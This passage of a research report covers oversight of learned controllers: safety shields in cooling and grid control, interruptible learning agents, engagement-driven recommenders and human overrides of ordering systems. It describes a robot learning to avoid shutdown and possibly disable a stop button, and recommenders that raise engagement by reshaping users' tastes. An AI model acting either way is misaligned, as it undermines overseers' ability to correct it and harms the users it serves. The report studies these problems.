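The disagreement is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, and α sets how cautious the estimate is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7°C. If the networks predict 6.5°C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, and α is 2, the cautious estimate is 6.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.1°C, so the controller rejects that combination of settings. The building's own control system then checks the chosen settings and can change them. If no combination is safe, control returns to the old rules.

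The trials used 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later readings. The controller could always satisfy the first group because it chose the settings. The constraints on later readings depended on the predictions, and the controller met them most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list every one in advance. Some sets of constraints left no permitted action.

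The team also found a dangerous fault in the prediction model. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical records contained little evidence of what changing them would do. The model often learned to ignore the settings and predict from current conditions alone. Its predictions matched the records well, but they would have been useless for a shield because they would have been nearly the same for a safe action and a dangerous one. The team caught the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as the chilled-water temperature, and checking whether predicted energy use changed as an expert would expect.

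Luo and colleagues measured savings by alternating daily between the learned controller and the old rules for three months and comparing hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison, although it covers only two sites.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan and colleagues ran a learned controller in a working data centre. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut cooling energy by 14–21% without breaking any safety or operating constraint. These results show that such control is practical, but rare failures may not appear in only about 12 weeks of operation.

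*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that operators increasingly use AI to optimise cooling, but warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what another facility could achieve.

Engineers now tend to introduce these systems in stages. For liquid-cooled supercomputers, *LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a plan that starts in a simulator and moves to tests with real hardware. The controller then runs in shadow mode, where it receives live readings and operators record its decisions without carrying them out, before it gradually takes control. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) say in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that shadow deployment does not work for heating and cooling. One likely reason is that a shadow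 test can't show how a room would respond to the controller's decisions.

Drawing on two projects in Austria, Zech and colleagues also recommend returning to conservative rules when sensor data become unreliable. This helps because every shield needs an accurate current state to predict the next one correctly. Correcting actions after the controller chooses them seems to help in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that a system combining such corrections with initial training on recorded behaviour broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on penalties in the reward.

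### Frequent blocking is a warning

When a shield blocks actions often, it prevents harm, but it also shows that the controller keeps proposing actions the shield predicts will be unsafe. In Malik's outage tests, the shield blocked about one in seven of the ordinary learned controller's actions and one in 800 of the two-level controller's. With a decision every five minutes, the shield would block 43 actions a day from the first controller and about one every three days from the second.

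The difference matters because no shield catches every dangerous action. Suppose each controller's blocked actions were all dangerous, and the shield misses 1% of such actions. A dangerous action from the first controller would get past the shield every two or three days, and one from the second about once every nine months.

An operator who looks only at survival figures can't tell how much a controller relies on its safety filter. In the outage tests, a two-level controller with a barrier-style filter survived all 200 steps on both the small grid and the larger one, but the filter blocked no actions on the small grid and 12.4 per run on the larger one. A low count of blocked actions doesn't prove safety either, because a shield with a faulty prediction model might block nothing.

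Shields can also prevent a controller from learning to behave better. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a shield may replace many unsafe actions with the same safe one. Suppose one proposal would load a line to 1.04 and another to 1.60. If the shield replaces both with taking no action, the controller receives the same reward for both and can't learn that the second was much worse. The controller may look safe throughout training while its policy remains dangerous without the shield.

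Cao and colleagues' solution is to blend the two actions:

action used = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as danger increases. If the learned controller's command to a generator is 100 megawatts and the safe controller's is 60, a weight of 0.25 gives 90 megawatts and a weight of 0.75 gives 70. Until λ reaches 1, the learned action still affects the result, so the learned controller can learn from its mistakes. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. Cao and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real cart balancing a pole. The method needs actions that can vary continuously, so it would not work for a switch that must be either open or closed.

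### Sudden handovers

Switching controllers abruptly can itself disturb a plant. If the learned controller runs a pump at 80% of full speed and the fallback controller would run it at 50%, an instant switch cuts the speed by more than a third. Temperatures and pressures then change elsewhere, and other equipment reacts. Zech and colleagues warn that rapid changes in settings put mechanical and thermal stress on equipment and shorten its life.

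The problem gets worse if conditions stay close to the switching point, because control may pass back and forth repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds. In the server room, the fallback controller could take over at 24°C and give control back only when the temperature drops to 22°C.

They can also phase in the new settings, but this takes time. If the handover delays the extra cooling by another five minutes, the room could warm by a further 1.5°C, so the switch would have to begin at 22.5°C instead of 24°C. The thresholds for returning control would need to change too. A plant may also keep reacting to the old controller's decisions for some time. When Luo and colleagues compared energy use, they left out the two hours after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results.

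### Learning from interruptions

A controller that keeps learning while it runs may also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner values the outdoor work more. Other systems might learn to disable the stop button.

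Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's actions. They call a learning system safely interruptible if its policy still approaches the one that would be best without interruptions. Whether a system has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward expected after each action in each state. After each step, they move the estimate toward one of these targets:

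Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning estimates an action's value using the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the next action the system actually takes, including one forced by an interruption. Suppose continuing a task is worth 10 points, being stopped is worth 0, and a person interrupts half the time. Ignoring immediate reward and discounting, Q-learning values the task at 10 and Sarsa values it at 5. If a detour that avoids interruptions is worth 6, Sarsa learns to take it and Q-learning does not.

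Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. They also proved a weaker version of the property for a modified ideal agent that learns to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must resist being shut down. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several agents learning at once.

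The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa rely on conditions that few industrial controllers meet. The system must have a finite number of states, be able to reach any state from any other, and keep trying every action in every state. A power grid controller can't try every action, because some would cause a blackout. The proofs also allow the stop button to fail at first, with its chance of working rising gradually to 100%, because constant interruptions could prevent the system from learning the task. Few operators would accept a button that may fail. The proofs cover systems that store values in a table, not neural networks, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safe in this sense. Malik's controllers use such a method, although they don't continue learning during the tests.

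The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested kept learning through daily retraining on new records. Much as Sarsa does, it learned from what actually followed each action, in this case the energy use, so an operator's intervention could affect its estimate of the preceding action. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting records of interruptions to avoid this is likely to introduce another bias. If operators mostly intervened on very hot days, for example, the controller would have fewer records of those days to learn from.

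Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. If an operator steps in because the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible controller will learn nothing from the correction and may repeat the action as soon as it regains control. To change its behaviour, engineers would have to correct the reward or give the controller a separate signal that the action was bad.

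## How can a recommender be overseen when harm builds up slowly?

A recommender chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. There is rarely a single moment when a person could step in to prevent harm, because most of its individual choices are harmless. People worry that thousands of these choices over months could make someone angrier at people who vote differently, or draw them back to betting videos they had tried to avoid.

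### How X builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. X describes two sources of candidate posts: accounts the user follows, and a search of the rest of the platform. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a request through the version from August 2026. The system gathers a few thousand candidates, and a neural network makes about sixty predictions for each one. These include the chances that this user will like the post, reply to it, watch its video or mark it "not interested". The software then multiplies each prediction *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

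score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₀p₆₀

After a few adjustments, such as cutting the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter, 50 posts survive and about 35 reach the user.

The network learns its predictions from past behaviour, but people set the weights. In August a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 5. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. The table shows how that change could affect two invented posts if every other weight stayed at its August value.

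| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score at −43.2 | Score at −55.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 4% | 0.25% | 0.117 | 0.086 |

The insult ranks first under the August weight because people are likely to reply to it. The photo ranks first under the December weight, although the user's tastes and the network's predictions are the same.

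The weights apply to predictions for one user, not to totals for a post. Some people calculated from a report's weight of −234 that one report cancels 468 likes, but JOPR points out that this is wrong. The weight is large to compensate for how rarely anyone reports a post.

### Why a shield is of little use

X already has something like a shield in its filtering system, which checks each post separately and can allow it, cover it with a warning or remove it from the feed. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the August release includes this system. It works for a post that is harmful in itself, but the insult in the table may not break any rule, and reading it once would hardly affect anybody.

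A recommender is harder to shield than a power line. Engineers know a power line's limit and can predict its load, but nobody knows how many hostile posts a person can read before their view of other people changes, and the effect of any single post is probably too small to measure.

The recommender also changes the people whose behaviour it learns from. Suppose it shows someone more political arguments, and they get into the habit of replying. The network learns to predict that this person is more likely to reply to arguments, so it shows them even more arguments. Those predictions may be accurate throughout, so a detector that looks for prediction errors would find nothing wrong.

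### Facebook's weights in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked internal documents, that the company had given posts 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. A post that started a furious argument could therefore score much higher than one that many people quietly enjoyed. Facebook's researchers warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and European political parties told the company that they had started posting more negative material because it did better.

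Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the narrower criticism in the documents that the weights rewarded hostile posts and encouraged people to write them. As with the traffic reward based on average speed, the metric rose while what it was meant to measure got worse.

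The company later reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

### Do people want the posts they react to?

Engagement usually means measurable reactions such as clicks, replies and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of whether engagement matches what people want, conducted with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in random order.

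The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings normally vary.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings toward political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
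| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political choices less than the recent tweets. Both lists depended on which accounts each person followed, so those choices can't fully explain the difference. However, the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude.

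A later study of 715 X users, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found a similar mismatch. The researchers scored each user and their posts on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched them. A person may reply to a post because they find it offensive, but the ranking formula counts the reply in the post's favour.

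### What happened when researchers changed the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect on people's feelings. They recruited X users in the United States during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The team classed a post as polarising if it showed at least four of these signs.

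The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the extension did not change. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller, but two separate experiments with opposite changes gave opposite results. Those who saw fewer polarising posts also felt less angry and sad while using the feed, although this difference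 was gone by the survey after the experiment.

Before the experiment changed their feeds, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6%, or roughly 17, were polarising. A filter that judged these posts one at a time would have had little reason to remove any particular one, but moving nearly all of them for a week had a measurable effect.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement and suggest that a platform could show fewer polarising posts with little loss of engagement. But people who saw fewer of these posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That drop of more than a third could be chance in a study of this size, but it would matter a great deal to a platform if it were real.

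### Predicting how a recommender will change people

Ideally, engineers would discover such effects before launching a recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using records from earlier systems. A neural network learns to infer each user's current preferences from what they chose and what else was on offer. Engineers can then use it to simulate a new recommender's next list, predict the user's choice, update the estimated preferences and repeat. This forecasts how thousands of users' tastes would change.

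Someone still has to decide which changes are bad, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a bad change. They ask whether the user would still value the recommended items under two other sets of preferences, and train the recommender on the total:

value now + value under initial preferences + value under "natural" preferences

A user's "natural" preferences are those they would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random. Suppose a system has turned a cooking fan into a betting fan. A betting video might be worth 1.0 to them now, −0.5 under their initial preferences and −0.3 under their natural ones, for a total of 0.2. A cooking video worth 0.6 under all three would total 1.8, so training would favour the cooking video.

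The team tested this on simulated users, whose tastes drifted toward whatever was easiest to satisfy. Some tastes were also more predictable than others, which created an incentive for a recommender to push users toward them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and two planned ahead using reinforcement learning. The figures are totals over each simulated user's history.

| Measure | Immediate engagement only | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with the two extra terms |
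|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' tastes. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had negative value. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so preventing a recommender from planning ahead would not fully solve the problem. Adding the extra terms worked, but engagement fell by 30% compared with the ordinary long-term recommender, and few companies would willingly accept that loss.

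Those recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. When Carroll and colleagues trained others using only the learned forecasts, the forecasts still ranked the safer system above the ordinary one. But they were less accurate for the ordinary system, where a warning was most needed. They overestimated its combined score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. For the safer system, the forecast was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52.

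Real people are harder to model, and nobody can look up their true preferences to check a forecast. A random feed is also a strange standard for how preferences would develop naturally, because most people find things through friends, habits and deliberate searches.

### Asking users what they want

A platform can add people's stated preferences to its ranking formula. It occasionally asks users whether they want to see more posts like the one in front of them, trains a network to predict their answers, and gives that prediction its own weight. In the two-post example, suppose this weight is 0.1 and the predicted chances of a "yes" are 70% for the photo and 30% for the insult. The photo gains 0.07 and the insult 0.03, which puts the photo first even under the August weights.

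When X's feed includes a survey, the code puts it in the twelfth position. But survey answers are scarce compared with clicks, and Milli and colleagues note that engagement is still the main target for ranking. Some researchers therefore look for behaviour that predicts what people say they value, or treat people's return to the platform as a sign that it served them well.

Stated preferences have their own bias. Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list.

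Many tweets had equal ratings. When the team broke these ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. The team had only twenty tweets to choose from, so the study doesn't show what a platform with millions of posts could achieve. Somebody also has to decide that hostility is bad even when the reader enjoys it, because that question can't be settled with a survey.

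### Keeping a comparison group for years

To detect slow harm, a platform can use a long-term holdout. It randomly assigns a small share of users to an older or simpler ranking method, leaves them there for months or years, and compares them with everyone else. Because the assignment is random, events such as an election or a recession affect both groups equally, so they don't distort the comparison.

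Large platforms have enough users to detect small effects this way. In the experiment that reduced polarising posts, 727 people were barely enough to detect a change of about 2 degrees. Detecting a change a tenth as large with the same confidence would take 100 times as many people, or about 73,000, which is a tiny fraction of a large platform's users.

Comparing most users with a group kept on a different feed can miss harm that reaches both groups. If the ranking formula encourages politicians to write angrier posts, users with a chronological feed will see those posts too, and the comparison will underestimate the harm. Milli and colleagues raise this problem when discussing experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on polarisation. Those results are evidence against a large, quick effect of ranking on individual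 users, but they can't rule out an effect on the whole network.

X's code also contains a holdout mechanism, but for a different purpose. JOPR found that it assigns each pairing of a post and a user to one of 100 groups, so that X can consistently withhold a chosen percentage of these pairings, which is zero by default. Even if X turned the mechanism on, every user would lose a few posts and keep the same ranking method, so X would have no separate group of people to compare after a year.

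### Testing the feedback buttons

Most platforms give users buttons for rejecting recommendations. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022 (*Quantitative study*). Its browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. For each volunteer, the extension randomly determined whether the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing. A sixth group did not get the button.

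Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented. Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it was similar to a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 of the 163 million pairs of videos, and a machine learning model estimated it for the rest.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
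|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

If someone would otherwise have seen 100 similar videos, pressing "not interested" would still leave about 89. In *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, Bonggolto reported a YouTube spokesperson's objection that Mozilla's study did not "take into account how our systems actually work". Mozilla accepts that one press may not mean the user wants to avoid an entire topic, and that people's later viewing could justify similar recommendations. But later viewing can't easily explain the differences between groups, because Mozilla randomly assigned what each person's button did.

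TikTok's "not interested" button did much better in a recent test. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to watch videos on a chosen topic. They copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts and had the copies behave differently. Because the copies shared a history, the researchers could attribute large differences in their feeds to what each one did next.

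In a test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. Skipping the videos reduced this to 16%, and marking them "not interested" reduced it to 4.75%, about the same as for an account with no history. The researchers then repeated the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in most runs.

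The stronger result doesn't necessarily mean TikTok's button is better than YouTube's. Out of 200 videos, the automated accounts rejected every one they recognised as on the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button only when they chose to. TikTok also hides the button in a menu that opens from "Share" or a long press, so many users may not know it exists.

The effect often didn't last. In the final stage, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and watched every video about it again. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic came back in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It still came back, but less often, among accounts that had used "not interested".

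A person who rediscovers cooking would want a recommender to show them more cooking videos. Someone trying to give up gambling might watch a betting clip in a weak moment and not want another, but viewing time alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. A control for the person avoiding gambling would have to keep working even when they watch betting clips.

### How long an outside audit stays valid

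Kaplan and colleagues carried out an algorithm audit, which *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) defines as repeatedly giving a system inputs and observing its outputs to infer how it works. Audits with simulated users need no cooperation from the platform, but they take a lot of work. Kaplan and colleagues had to get around the protection on TikTok's network traffic and work out the app's undocumented data formats to record and copy viewing histories.

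The results can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got substantially different findings. Repeating them took about nine person-months. Small differences in how the simulated users behaved also changed the outcome. Mozilla's figures are more than four years old, so they are weak evidence about YouTube's buttons today. Regular tests using the same method would be more useful than occasional large ones.

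### What published ranking code reveals

Outsiders can use published code to decide when to repeat a test. Mick's comparison of releases shows that X changed the "not interested" weight four times between August and December 2026, making it more negative each time. When Twitter published an earlier version of its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback, because it meant that users could improve their feeds by rejecting posts. But how much one press of "not interested" changes the feed also depends on how far the network's predictions move afterwards, which takes an experiment to measure.

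The predictions come from training data, so a list of weights reveals little about them. An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that a model trained on engagement can learn, without anyone at X writing a rule to favour angry posts, that anger keeps people on the platform. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said more broadly that the code X released in January, before publishing the weights, didn't help people understand how the platform works.

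Later releases contain more but still have gaps. In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, and its code describes ignoring predicted replies when ranking those posts. This would address a problem like the one Facebook had in 2018. But Mick notes that the final switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so outsiders can't confirm that it is active.

### Controls in plain language

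Some platforms now let people describe in words what they want to see. In December 2025, Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which shows users the topics it associates with them and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less often. Threads followed in early 2026 with Dear Algo, which adjusts a person's feed for three days after they post a request. Software still has to convert each request into numbers that the ranking system can use.

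The YouTube and TikTok audits covered buttons, so they provide no evidence about these features. Researchers could adapt Kaplan and colleagues' method by copying an account, entering a request in only one copy and comparing the feeds for several weeks. They would need to check whether the requested change lasts when the user keeps watching the old topic, and whether asking for "less politics" also removes news the user wanted.

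### Adjustable features inside the model

A recommender may represent a user as a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which each number mixes many tastes. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It converts the embedding *x* into a much longer list, keeps only the few largest values and sets the rest to zero. It then uses this sparse list, *a*, to reconstruct the original:

x → a → x̂

Training minimises the difference between *x* and the reconstruction x̂. Because only a few values can be active at once, each one tends to specialise. Researchers label each value by looking at which users or items activate it. If one turns out to represent horror films, they can lower it, reconstruct the embedding and see whether the system recommends fewer horror films.

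*From Knots to Knobs* (2026) applies this to collaborative filtering, which recommends items by finding patterns in what many people chose, without any text. Most of the values it examined each corresponded to a single concept, and changing them steered the recommendations. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses the same technique to control popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular.

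Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. It could also make a control more durable, because a platform could hold the betting feature at zero even after the user watches a betting clip, provided that one feature captures the topic well enough. But a feature for betting is much easier to find than one for videos a person will later regret, because the training data record what people chose, not how they felt about it months later. To learn whether turning a feature down helps people, the platform would still have to ask them and keep a comparison group long enough for any effect to show.

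## What happens when people override automated ordering and dispatch?

Logistics staff can often override a controller by replacing its decision with their own, whereas a user who dislikes a recommendation can do little more than press a button. Several companies have measured the results of these overrides. An ordering system learns what matters to the business mostly through costs, and knowing this helps in judging whether an override improves on the original decision.

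### How costs determine an order

The newsvendor problem takes its name from a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many customers will come. Too few copies means lost sales, and too many means unsold paper. The best order *q* satisfies:

P(demand ≤ q) = cost of a lost sale / (cost of a lost sale + cost of an unsold unit)

If a lost sale costs 4 and an unsold unit costs 1, the right side is 4/5, so the seller should stock enough to cover 80% of demand outcomes. Suppose demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. The 80th unit has a 21% chance of preventing a lost sale, which saves 0.84 on average, and a 79% chance of going unsold, which costs 0.79 on average, so it is just worth buying. The 81st would only break even, so the seller buys 80.

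Now suppose someone enters the cost of a lost sale as 1 by mistake. The formula gives 1/2, and the system orders 50.

| Daily average | Order of 80 | Order of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some customers find nothing left | 20% | 50% |
| Lost sales | 2.1 | 12.75 |
| Unsold units | 31.6 | 12.25 |
| Cost according to the mistaken settings | 33.7 | 25.0 |
| True cost | 40.0 | 63.25 |

The true cost is 58% higher, but the system's own figures show an improvement. The system orders the same sensible-looking amount every day and wastes little, so an anomaly detector would miss the problem.

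The mistake also distorts the sales data. A shop records its sales but not the customers who left with nothing, so recorded sales never exceed 50. If someone later corrects the cost to 4, a system that forecasts from raw sales will still order 50, because that is the 80th percentile of recorded sales.

### Amazon's ordering system

Amazon has tested a learned policy for ordering stock, described in *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022). Each week, the policy chooses how much of each product to buy based on the product's stock, outstanding orders, past demand, web page views, price, cost and brand, and the time until the next public holiday. The policy's reward is sales revenue minus the cost of purchases.

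The team built a simulator by replaying real sales histories. They assumed that Amazon's orders don't affect what customers want, so they could use the same history to calculate what any other series of orders would have earned. They used page views to estimate demand for products that were out of stock. If 6% of views normally lead to a purchase and a product gets 500 views while it is out of stock, the simulator adds 30 units to that week's demand.

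They trained the policy on 104 weeks of data for 80,000 products and tested it on the last 19 weeks of the dataset. Starting from the stock that a newsvendor rule would have left, the learned policy earned 79% as much as a policy with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 65% for the newsvendor rule. A version of that rule with a better allowance for delivery times reached 74%, which means that much of the improvement didn't require a neural network.

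Amazon then ran a 26-week live test that randomly divided 10,000 products between the learned policy and its existing system, which used a newsvendor rule. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, and the difference in revenue was not statistically significant. This is better evidence than the simulation, which assumed that suppliers always deliver orders in full. But Madeka and colleagues give no margin of error for revenue, so the test may have missed a small loss of sales. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* overlooks this test when it describes the evidence on learned ordering before 2026 as limited to benchmarks.

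### Alibaba's full rollout

The largest documented deployment is at Alibaba. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 a single learned policy has controlled orders for all the products the company manages on its Tmall shopping site, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

Because Alibaba can't observe unmet demand, it trains the policy on two figures it can measure instead of estimating the cost of lost sales. One is the share of days that end with a product out of stock, and the other is turnover time, which is average stock divided by average daily sales. In one set of tests, the objective weighted a 1% fall in the out-of-stock share about the same as a two-day fall in turnover time. But the out-of-stock share counts a day the same whether one customer or a thousand couldn't buy the product.

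The policy takes in 190 numbers about a product, including upcoming promotions and trends on social media. It doesn't output an order directly:

order = max(target stock − stock on hand or on the way, 0)

The network supplies a constant and weights for recent and longer-term past demand and for near and more distant forecasts. Together, these determine the target. If the target is 500 units and the warehouse has 380 in stock or on the way, the policy orders 120. A buyer who finds an order strange can therefore check whether the target or the stock count caused it. In tests on past data, a policy that used the same learning algorithm without this structure had products out of stock on 10% more days and held stock about six days longer.

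Alibaba first piloted the system in July 2024 on 10% of imported products, and their turnover time fell by 9.5 days compared with the rest. The company had picked products with serious stock problems, though, and some of those would probably have improved anyway. In April 2025 it extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. It then simulated what the old system would have done that month with the actual delivery times. By this comparison, the learned policy reduced turnover time by one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimates that the policy saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

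### Matching drivers and riders at Lyft

The ride-hailing company Lyft uses a learned system to decide which driver should collect which passenger. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that it estimates how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. Leaving out cancellations and discounting, the value of a match is:

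fare + expected earnings at the destination − expected earnings at the current location

Suppose a driver in Oakland can expect to earn $225. A $45 trip to a place where drivers can expect $200 is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20. A $20 trip to an airport short of drivers, where they can expect $240, is worth $35. The system scores the airport trip higher even though the fare is lower. Every few seconds it finds the set of matches with the highest total value, then updates its estimates from the results.

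In 2021 Lyft tested the learned system by switching it on and off for a month in every region. An ordinary A/B test would not have worked, because better matching for half the passengers also changes where drivers are available for the other half. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after the system came on, so the team used long blocks of time and discarded data from around each switch. With the system on, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver was 13% lower, and passengers cancelled 3% fewer requests. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere.

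Staff can't review individual matches when thousands of requests arrive every minute, but they have more influence over the design. Lyft rejected deep neural networks for this task because they weren't transparent enough, and built the estimates from simple factors such as place and time, which staff can draw on a map. An early version still made poor matches in a significant number of cases because it left out some complications of the real service.

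### Amazon's warehouse robots

The evidence is weaker for DeepFleet, Amazon's set of models for coordinating warehouse robots. When Amazon announced DeepFleet in 2025, it said the models would cut the robots' travel time by 10% but did not describe a test. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), reports how well four models forecast the robots' movements. The best model overall uses a robot's position, direction, destination, load and surroundings to predict its next action, such as moving forward or waiting.

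The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of training. Over 60 seconds, the best model's predicted paths were about 9 metres off on average, and its estimate of the time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. The test measured how well the model predicts traffic under the existing coordination software, not whether the robots would move faster if the model helped to direct them.

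### Merchants who could overrule a stocking tool

None of these tests measured whether people could improve on the system's decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested this at a car-parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could overrule it. For each product, the researchers randomly divided the stores to compare profits under the tool's decision with profits under the merchants'.

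The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. In one analysis of 4,320 products, the profit lost by following the tool on a growing product was nearly four times the profit gained by following it on a mature one. The overrides still lost money overall because the merchants used them on so many older products.

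A part for a recent car model has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know that thousands of those cars are about to need repairs. That would explain the pattern, although the experiment didn't test this. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit of its merchants' judgement by letting them overrule the tool only on growing products.

### Why a little control helps

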